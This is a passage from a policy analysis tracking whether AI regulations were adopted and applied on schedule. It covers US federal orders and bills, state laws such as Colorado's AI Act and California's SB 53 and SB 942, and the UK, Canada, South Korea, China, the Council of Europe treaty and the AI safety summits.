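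- **The National AI Research Resource.** This pilot programme gives researchers access to computing power and data. It continued after the revocation, and Trump's own AI plan endorsed it.

The lists of AI uses began with Trump's 2020 order, and Congress later required them by law, so they never depended on Biden's order. In these few cases, programmes that helped researchers or governed the agencies survived better than duties on AI developers.

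### Trump's order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to stop states from imposing heavy rules on AI. It relies largely on *preemption*, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) lists the deadlines for the Justice and Commerce Departments. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), lists those for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

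| Task | Due | Latest known position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January | Kept |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by 22 June | Non-delivery |
| Commerce notice withholding some broadband money from states with such laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by 22 June | Non-delivery |
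| FTC policy statement on AI and consumer law | 11 March 2026 | Proposal published on 1 July | Delay |
| FCC proceeding on a national AI reporting standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | No list by 22 June, so no due date | Undecided |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported in late April that all three tasks due on 11 March were still unfinished. The FTC told Axios that its statement would come out "very soon". Two months later, Jung (2026) found in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

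The FTC acted on 1 July, 16 weeks late, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). It issued only a proposal, which was open for public comment until 31 July. Under the proposal, AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends (FTC, 2026). The FTC also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. If the proposal counts as delivery, the FTC took 202 days to meet a 90-day deadline, a schedule ratio of about 2.2. If only a final statement counts, the ratio is above 2.5, because the comment period ran to day 232.

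The broadband money comes from a federal programme that pays for internet connections in places without good service, and about $20 billion of it remained unspent. On 30 June the official in charge told a House subcommittee that guidance on using it would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early September her agency directed some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service, but said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). The rules for the money Trump had threatened to withhold were therefore still incomplete almost six months after the deadline. Earlier in the year, Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* noted that it was unclear how the Commerce Department would enforce the threat.

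The FCC's 90-day deadline starts only when Commerce publishes its list. The FCC's chair said the agency would open the proceeding, FedScoop reported, but until Commerce publishes the list, the FCC can't miss its deadline even if it does nothing. A count of missed deadlines would therefore include only Commerce's, even though a planner is waiting for results from both agencies.

The order also called for a recommendation to Congress for a national AI law but set no deadline for it. The White House published the recommendation in March 2026. Axios described it as four pages long and more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

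Even the task finished on time had achieved little by the summer. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no indication by mid-June that the White House had itself sued a state or withheld money, although the Justice Department had joined a company's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. States had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

Promises to deregulate therefore slip too. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* shows that some lawyers expected the order's deadlines to change AI regulation significantly. A company that relied on those deadlines to free it from state rules was in as bad a position as a safety group that relied on the EU's high-risk duties starting in August.

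Axios pointed to the difficulty of writing, within 90 days, new policies that would stand up in court. A lack of political will seems a less likely explanation for the missed deadlines, since the President had made this a priority. As in the EU, written documents ran late. Commerce and the FTC had to produce legal arguments that opponents would attack, while the Justice Department only had to set up a team.

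The four sets of results compare as follows.

| Requirements | Number | Confirmed done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of 2019 and 2020 and the 2020 Act, as of November 2022 | 45 | 12 | 27% |
| Biden order, due within 90 days | 21 | 11 | 52% |
| Biden order, due within 180 days | 69 | 49 | 71% |
| Trump's December 2025 order, due by 11 March 2026 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The two Biden rows overlap, and the shares don't all measure the same thing. The Stanford figures are minimums, because agencies may have done more than they made public. The low figure for Trump's latest order reflects known misses, but it covers only four tasks.

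### The AI Action Plan

Trump's order of January 2025 also gave White House advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to submit an AI action plan to the President. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. The advisers appear to have met the deadline, since it was for submission and not publication.

The plan lists over 90 federal actions, according to Software Improvement Group, but gives dates for hardly any. An agency can therefore ignore most of the list for years without missing a deadline, and nobody can calculate a schedule ratio for the list. Even if agencies carry out much of the plan, it is a poor guide to when anything will happen.

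Other documents set deadlines for some of the plan's ideas. The plan suggested limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. The December order gave Commerce a version of this task with a deadline, which Commerce missed. On the day the plan was released, Trump also gave OMB 120 days to write guidance on keeping ideological bias out of the AI that agencies buy. OMB took 141 days, a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio was similar when OMB replaced Biden's AI guidance, which took 70 days instead of 60. OMB's guidance for agencies was only slightly late, while the attempts to override state law ran months behind.

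### Bills in Congress

A bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the two-year term ends, and the current term ends in early January 2027. Like any other proposal, a failed bill counts as a slipped commitment only if someone had promised a date for it.

Congress has passed some narrow AI laws, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. It has not passed a general law on AI safety or on preempting state AI laws.

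In June 2025 Republican Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1, Jung reports. Supporters also failed to attach a moratorium to other must-pass legislation. After those failures, Trump issued his executive order to preempt state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

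In 2026 the proposals became more varied. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft in March that would override conflicting state laws. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell proposed establishing CAISI in law and having it help agencies write voluntary best practices. Jung argues that their proposal could displace state laws indirectly, by letting federal agencies occupy the whole field.

The main bipartisan attempt came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would override, for three years, state rules on how companies develop AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). States could still regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws to it. Despite these concessions, a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue, and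 the AI company Anthropic wanted any preemption to be read narrowly.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the best-known safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them.

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw more willingness to regulate but warned that it might not happen quickly. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats had asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. The Speaker had not promised such a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats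 confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the President still opposed regulation.

None of these general bills had become law by early December 2026. The moratorium failed in the Senate, and the others will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. These bills count toward the share of proposed AI laws that Congress passes, which is so far zero for broad laws, rather than toward a base rate for slippage. The dates that Congress set for agencies in the AI in Government Act do count toward slippage because they were legal duties, and agencies missed all four.

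The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain, but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Oversight is easier because committees can question agencies without the President's consent, while a new law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

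Tougher oversight could also affect whether agencies meet their deadlines, if the hearings that followed the 2022 audit are a guide. But it would probably affect only some deadlines, because Democratic committee chairs have much more reason to ask what happened to federal safety testing than to press the Commerce Department for its overdue list of state laws to challenge.

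## What happens to US state AI laws after they are signed?

Narrow state AI laws have mostly taken effect on time, but the broadest one never applied in its original form. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was due to take effect for companies on 1 February 2026. Legislators postponed it twice and removed its main duties, and the rest is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California's law on the most advanced AI models and Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images took effect on their original dates.

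### What Colorado adopted in 2024

Colorado enacted SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024, becoming the first US state with a comprehensive AI law (Boudjalis, *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*). Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation of AI.

The Act drew partly on the EU AI Act and covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) summarises its requirements. A bank that used AI to assess loan applications would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination, assess the system's impact, tell applicants about the system and let them appeal. The company that developed the software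 would have had its own duty of care, and would have had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks.

### Two postponements

Legislators could not agree on changes during their regular session in 2025, so Polis, who was worried about the cost to businesses and to state and local government, called a special session that August. Legislators still could not agree on the substance and changed only the date. On 28 August 2025, Polis signed the bill postponing the law to 30 June 2026.

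The new date looked doubtful from the start. National Law Review's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) pointed out within days that the next regular session would end in May 2026. If legislators agreed on amendments then, the attorney general would have only weeks to write rules, and employers only weeks to prepare. The delay gave legislators time to negotiate, but companies had little reason to start complying with a text that might change.

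A working group appointed by Polis drafted a replacement law based on disclosure, and legislators introduced it as SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the House passed it by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate approved the final version by 34 to 1. Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old law was due to apply.

The schedule ratio, counted in days from the signing of the 2024 Act, is:

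$$\frac{\text{17 May 2024 to 1 January 2027}}{\text{17 May 2024 to 1 February 2026}} = \frac{959}{625} \approx 1.53$$

The first postponement alone gave a ratio of 1.24. The final ratio is provisional until January and applies only to the duties that remain in the law. It is close to the 1.67 for the EU's listed high-risk uses, which include many of the same decisions.

### What Colorado removed and what it kept

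The replacement regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, health care, education or public services. The table draws on EPIC's account, the legislature's summary and a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

| Duty in the 2024 Act | In the 2026 replacement |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Removed |
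| Risk management programme | Removed |
| Impact assessments | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination risks to the attorney general | Removed |
| Developers give documentation to the businesses using their systems | Kept, with less to disclose |
| Notice to the people affected | Kept, and a prominent public notice can be enough |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Kept, due within 30 days |
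| Correction of wrong data, and human review | Kept, with review only where commercially reasonable |
| Record keeping | Kept, for at least three years |

Most of the removed duties were meant to find or prevent discrimination before it harmed anyone. The remaining duties mostly help people understand and challenge a decision after it is made. A bank must still explain why it refused a loan, but this law no longer requires it to check in advance whether its software treats some groups unfairly. Until 2030, the attorney general must also usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action.

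Not every change favoured companies. The new law sets out how developers and the businesses using their systems share liability under existing discrimination law, and it voids contract terms that would shield either from liability for its own violations. Lowenstein Sandler thinks the new definition broadens the law's reach, and LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* argues that more businesses now fall under it. EPIC is more critical because many industries likely to use such systems are exempt.

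Counted as a single commitment, the 2024 Act has been both delayed and diluted. The result is worse if each duty is scored separately, because the four removed duties then count as reversals.

### The xAI lawsuit and the pause in enforcement

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the 2024 Act. According to National Law Review, xAI mainly argued that the Act's discrimination rules would violate the constitutional right to free speech by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to match the state's preferred viewpoints. It also argued that the Act violated equal protection and due process and interfered with trade between states.

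On 24 April, the US Justice Department moved to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The previous December, President Trump had ordered the department to challenge such laws.

No judge has ruled on whether the Act is constitutional. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the case because legislators might soon replace the law, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. Weiser's office also said it would not write rules or enforce the Act until the legislative session and any resulting rulemaking were over, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026).

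The court agreed on 27 April. Under U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), the pause covers the replacement law as well, and it ends only after several steps:

1. Weiser adopts final rules.
2. Within 28 days, xAI asks for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.
3. The court rules on that request.
4. Fourteen days after the ruling, violations start to count. Weiser may not investigate or punish anything that happened earlier.

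Suppose Weiser adopts the rules on 1 January 2027, the last day the statute allows. xAI could then wait until 29 January to file its request. Even if the judge ruled that day, Weiser could not penalise companies for violations up to 12 February, and a ruling would probably take much longer. Colorado's gap has no known end, unlike the EU's gap between its duties on general-purpose models and its power to fine. If xAI never files, perhaps because the replacement dropped most of what it objected to, the order sets no other date for enforcement to begin.

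Legislators had tried twice in 2025 to rewrite the 2024 Act before xAI sued, so the lawsuit alone does not explain the Act's defeat. The suit probably added urgency, and it certainly removed the threat of enforcement in the summer of 2026.

Minnesota responded differently to the same company. Its ban on "nudification" technology, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, was due to start on 1 August 2026. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. The state opposed the request, and the judge refused it because xAI had waited until three days before the law took effect. In September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, citing the company's delay and the lack of irreparable harm. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that Minnesota could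 therefore enforce the law while the case continued. xAI has appealed.

The two laws differ greatly, and Colorado had a replacement on the way when it agreed to wait. Still, when someone sues over a state law, planners should check whether the state is defending the law's start date.

### Colorado's rules in late 2026

The replacement law requires Colorado Attorney General Weiser to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the law's duties begin. His office published a first draft on 11 August. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, it promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the revision is dated 6 October, 13 days late. The public hearing took place on 26 October as planned.

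Much of the argument has been about when software "materially influences" a decision, because that determines whether the law applies. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests. If an employer's software scores job applicants and a manager also reads every CV, the score counts as a material influence under the first test unless its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second test, which is easier on the employer, the score may not count if the CVs played a significantly larger role.

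The October draft adopted the second test, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. However, the draft still presumes that the score influenced the decision if the manager saw the score and the decision matched it. The employer can rebut this by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information. The Chamber wants the presumption removed because a manager who reaches the same conclusion as the software for separate reasons would have to prove it.

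The Chamber also asked that duties under the rules start at least twelve months after the final version is published. Weiser's office kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber's view is that businesses cannot plan around this, since a statement of policy does not bind later enforcement. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules, and EPIC testified in favor of them at the hearing.

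On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date. Companies may have only days or weeks to read the final rules before they apply. If the rules become final after about 10 December, companies will have less time than EU companies had with the final Code of Practice.

### California's three laws

California's best-known AI safety bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he found it overly burdensome for developers. He then set up an expert working group on frontier models, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). On 29 September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety law in the country.

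SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework, report critical safety incidents and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. In 2024 legislators had considered requiring outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down, but SB 53 requires neither, as the law firm Kilpatrick (2025) notes. Skadden adds that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

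Most of SB 53 took effect as scheduled on 1 January 2026, with some provisions planned for later, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), so it counts as kept. Planners who had counted on SB 1047 did not get the audits it would have required, but this is not slippage because the bill was vetoed.

SB 53 took effect 94 days after it was signed, compared with the 625 days Colorado planned for its law. The short interval may have helped SB 53 start on time. Colorado's legislature met in regular and special session before the law's original start date, giving opponents two chances to change it, while California's legislature did not meet between SB 53's signing and its start. SB 53 also applies to only a handful of companies and mainly requires documents. The Colorado Act would have covered employers, banks, landlords and hospitals, many of which did not develop the systems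 they used.

But California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, also applied to relatively few companies, and it took effect late. The law covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put hidden markings in the images, video and audio their systems generate, offer users a visible label, and supply a free tool for detecting such content. Newsom signed it on 19 September 2024, and it was due to start on 1 January 2026. AlgeriaTech News' *A New Baseline for Generative AI Disclosure* reports that in October 2025 he signed an amendment, AB 853, that moved the start to 2 August 2026. The law started that day, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). It took effect 682 days after signing instead of the planned 469, a schedule ratio of 1.45.

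The amendment to SB 942 delayed the law without weakening it, and added duties for large online platforms, sites that host generative AI systems and makers of recording devices. These duties begin in 2027 and 2028. The delay resembles the EU's four-month extension for content generators already on sale. Both rules required companies to build new technical features, which is a much larger engineering task than publishing the safety framework that SB 53 requires.

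### New York, Texas and Virginia

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed as part of the deal that made it law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did in early 2026. The amended Act is closer to SB 53. It drops the ban on release and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

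The RAISE Act has been both delayed and diluted relative to the text that Hochul signed. That text would have taken effect 90 days after signature, but the amended date is 1 January 2027, a schedule ratio of about 4. This is a weaker example of slippage than Colorado's, because Hochul announced the agreed changes when she signed, so nobody had much reason to plan around the 90 days. However, safety groups that had supported the bill since June lost its strongest provision.

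Texas narrowed its law before adopting it. An early bill would have put duties like Colorado's on private businesses that used high-risk AI. The version that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 mainly prohibits certain intentional misuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as scheduled, so it counts as a kept commitment.

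Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. The veto does not count as slippage either. Virginia, Texas and Colorado all considered requiring businesses to assess high-risk AI for discrimination in advance, but no such requirement from these bills is in force.

### How many state laws hold?

| Law | First date | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
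|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | 1 February 2026 | Narrower version due 1 January 2027 | Delay and dilution |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Applied on that date | Kept |
| California SB 942 | 1 January 2026 | Applied on 2 August 2026, with duties added | Delay |
| New York RAISE Act | 90 days after signature | Weaker version due 1 January 2027 | Delay and dilution |
| Texas AI law | 1 January 2026 | Applied on that date | Kept |
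| Minnesota nudification ban | 1 August 2026 | Applied on that date | Kept |
| Connecticut AI law, first duties | 1 October 2026 | Applied on that date | Kept |
| Illinois SB 315, outside audits | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due | Undecided |

Connecticut's first duties include one requiring employers that announce mass layoffs to disclose whether AI played a part (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The Illinois law requires the largest developers to undergo an independent safety audit every year, reviving an idea that California dropped (Terms.Law, 2026).

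Three of the seven decided laws slipped, or 43%. Leaving out the RAISE Act, because of the way Hochul signed it, gives two of six. Neither figure is a base rate for state AI laws in general, because laws that provoke lawsuits and special sessions are much more likely to appear in this list. The law firm Pillsbury counts more than 20 new AI laws signed by Newsom, many of which took effect on 1 January 2026. If ten of those started on time and unamended, adding them would lower the slippage rate to 18%. Calculating a base rate would require the later history of every law, including the obscure ones.

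The higher figure may still be more relevant to a safety plan, because such plans usually depend on ambitious laws. Even a cautious planner would have had little warning of the changes. Polis signed Colorado's first postponement 157 days before the date it replaced, and Newsom signed California's 80 days before. Colorado's second postponement came only 47 days before, when many companies would already have needed to start their impact assessments.

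## How have other countries and international agreements fared?

Outside the EU and the United States, most attempts at a broad AI law have failed or stalled before adoption. In 2024 Britain promised a law on the most powerful models, but its business secretary rejected the idea in December 2026. Canada's bill lapsed, and China dropped a general AI law from its legislative plan. South Korea's law and China's narrower rules started on time, though South Korea's started without fines. Governments have held the AI summits they promised but have not agreed on the shared risk thresholds they promised at one of them.

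### The United Kingdom's missing law

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Jones (2026) in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. Labour won the election and softened the promise within weeks. In the King's Speech, where the monarch reads out the government's planned laws, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The speech covered more than 35 bills but did not propose a specific AI law, according to Coulter in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*.

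Later that month the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a consultation would start "shortly". It still had not started more than a year later, when an opposition MP quoted him in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025). Observers had first expected the bill by the end of 2024. By March 2025 the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) did not expect it before the summer, "if at all".

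Ministers kept repeating the promise. In January 2025 the government confirmed in a parliamentary answer that it intended to introduce binding requirements (UK Parliament 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). It also planned to make its testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, permanent. The minister Feryal Clark came closest to giving a date on 7 July 2025, when she wrote that the government planned to publish a consultation "later this year" (Clark 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The next day she told another MP that the government "will bring forward AI legislation".

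By November a minister in the House of Lords could not confirm the timing of any bill (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate*, 2025). In January 2026 Narayan replied to a question about the timetable that the government does not speculate on future legislation (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Liberal Democrat peer complained that neither the consultation nor a draft law had appeared after 18 months, according to a debate published by Westminster Brief. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill.

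Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan joined the cabinet as AI minister. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that the copyright claim was overstated, because no law forbids training on unlicensed material, although the owners may sue the developer. Narayan's argument also leaves out models built abroad and used in Britain, which are the main concern because American and Chinese companies develop most of the advanced models.

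On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI and said that testing before release should not be a legal requirement. His main reason was that Britain might lose access to the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain creates a new regulator. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

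The concern about access is reasonable, since the institute depends on companies' cooperation, but that was already true in 2024, when Labour made the promise. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew the opposite conclusion from that dependence. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, and called for legal powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment.

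The bill never had a date, so it does not count as slippage under the rules used here. Labour technically has until the next election, due by August 2029, to keep its manifesto promise. The consultation was due by the end of 2025 and counts as non-delivery.

Some of the promised powers may still come through another law. In October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover AI cyber risks and loss of control. A week later the government tabled an amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents occur, with further rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies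 and test their products anywhere in the world. Even that power would fall short of requiring every developer to test before release.

Labour did keep a narrower promise from the same manifesto sentence, to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament made creating them an offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the offence took effect in February 2026.

### Canada and Brazil

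Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The Act would have required companies to assess "high-impact" AI systems and reduce their risks, but left much of the detail, including which systems counted as high-impact, to later regulations. The government expected to spend about two years writing those regulations and said the Act would take effect no sooner than 2025.

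The bill was still in a House of Commons committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and Parliament's session ended. It lapsed that day, along with all other unfinished government bills. Because "no sooner than 2025" was only an earliest date, the lapse does not count as slippage. But a company that had expected duties around 2025 still had only a voluntary code from 2023.

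Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the government would not bring the Act back in its old form and would put more weight on economic benefits. He promised a new national AI strategy by the end of 2025, then postponed it to 2026. Canada did keep a smaller promise, made in its April 2024 budget, to create an AI safety institute, which opened that November.

Brazil's bill got further, passing the Senate in December 2024 after several postponed votes. It would regulate AI by level of risk, as the EU does, and give people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation and to human review. The Senate had narrowed the bill to win votes, for example by taking social media algorithms off the high-risk list.

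The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee planned to vote in 2025 but postponed the vote to 2026. If the Chamber changes the text, the Senate must consider the changes before the bill can go to the president. Brazil has therefore missed a planned date for the committee vote but has not missed any date for passing the law.

### South Korea's law without fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The law took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, although some companies and lawmakers had asked for more time. It supports the industry but also places duties on companies. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output. Operators of "high-impact" systems, in areas such as health care and hiring, must manage risks and provide human oversight. Developers of models trained with at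 least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must assess and reduce safety risks.

The science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The duties have therefore applied since January 2026, but no company can be fined before January 2027. Measured from the law's publication in January 2025, the schedule ratio is 1 for the duties and at least 2 for the fines:

$$\text{duties: } \frac{12}{12} = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{fines: } \frac{\geq 24}{12} \geq 2$$

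Korea's duties already cover products on sale, so its approach avoids one drawback of the EU's postponement, the lasting exemption for systems sold before the new start date. Companies also get a year to learn the rules. They needed that time because the ministry was taking comments on the detailed decree until 22 December 2025, a month before the law began.

It is harder to say how much a duty without fines changes what companies do. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so the grace period removes little financial pressure on a large developer. Reputation and relations with the government are more likely reasons for such a company to comply, and both have applied since January 2026.

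### China's narrow rules

China's cabinet, the State Council, listed an AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans as a draft it was preparing to submit to the national legislature. The 2025 plan left it out. Because "preparing to submit" did not commit the State Council to a date, it abandoned an intention rather than missed a deadline.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, worked with other ministries to issue a series of rules on particular uses of AI. The four below all took effect on their original dates.

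| Rule | Issued | Start date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 60 |
| "Deep synthesis", such as face swaps and cloned voices | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 46 |
| Generative AI services offered to the public | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 36 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 178 |

The labelling rule is the one most comparable to Western rules. It requires visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden markings in the files, and platforms must check for them. The EU and California gave companies more time to meet similar duties but still postponed them, though the EU did so only for systems already on sale. The engineering is much the same, so technical difficulty can't fully explain those delays.

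One difference is that China published the technical standard for the labels alongside the rule, and both took effect on the same day. The regulator also relied on powers in existing cybersecurity and data laws, so no legislature had to vote. As with California's SB 53, opponents had little time to seek a postponement before each rule took effect.

The regulator also set its dates late in the process, which makes them easier to keep. It published a draft of the generative AI rule in April 2023, listened to objections, softened the text and then set a start date five weeks away. The draft had required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final rule requires them to take effective steps to improve it. Brussels and Colorado fixed their dates first and heard many of the objections afterwards. A perfect record on final dates therefore leaves out changes that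 would have counted as dilution if they had come a few months later.

Democracies can copy some of this, as California did with SB 53 and the EU did with its new ban on AI systems that create intimate images without consent. But they can't easily copy a regulator that faces no independent court or opposition party. Narrow rules also leave gaps. China's mostly cover content and services offered to the public, and do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

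### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in early 2025.

A signature expresses support but doesn't bind a state to the treaty's duties. A state takes on those duties only by ratifying the treaty, usually with its parliament's approval. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No signatory had ratified it by the end of 2025, nearly sixteen months after it opened for signature.

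The Council of Europe's AI convention has no target date for entry into force, so it can't be late. Two earlier Council conventions give a rough idea of how long it might take. The convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, including three from member states, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force 31 months later, in July 2004. The 1981 data protection convention took 56 months. At those speeds, the AI convention would take effect between April 2027 and May 2029.

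Even then, it will require less of companies than its description as a binding treaty suggests. Each state must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but may use other measures to address risks from the rest of the private sector. National security is outside its scope.

### What governments promised at the summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. They also backed a scientific report on those risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to be published before the next summit. An interim version came out days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. France was supposed to host an in-person summit a year after Bletchley but held it in February 2025, three months late.

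At Seoul, ten countries and the EU said they would build a network of AI safety institutes, and the network first met that November. A wider group of 27 countries and the EU made a more ambitious promise to work out shared *risk thresholds*, the points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without further safeguards. For example, a model might be able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The governments aimed to have proposals ready to discuss before the Paris summit. Companies also made their own pledges on thresholds at Seoul.

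The governments had not agreed such thresholds by the Paris summit, where the declaration was mostly about access, sustainability and economic benefits. Britain, which had started the summit series, and the United States declined to sign it. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration at the Delhi summit in February 2026, but it was voluntary and also set no thresholds. In November 2026, thirty months after Seoul, the Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's own arrangements, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

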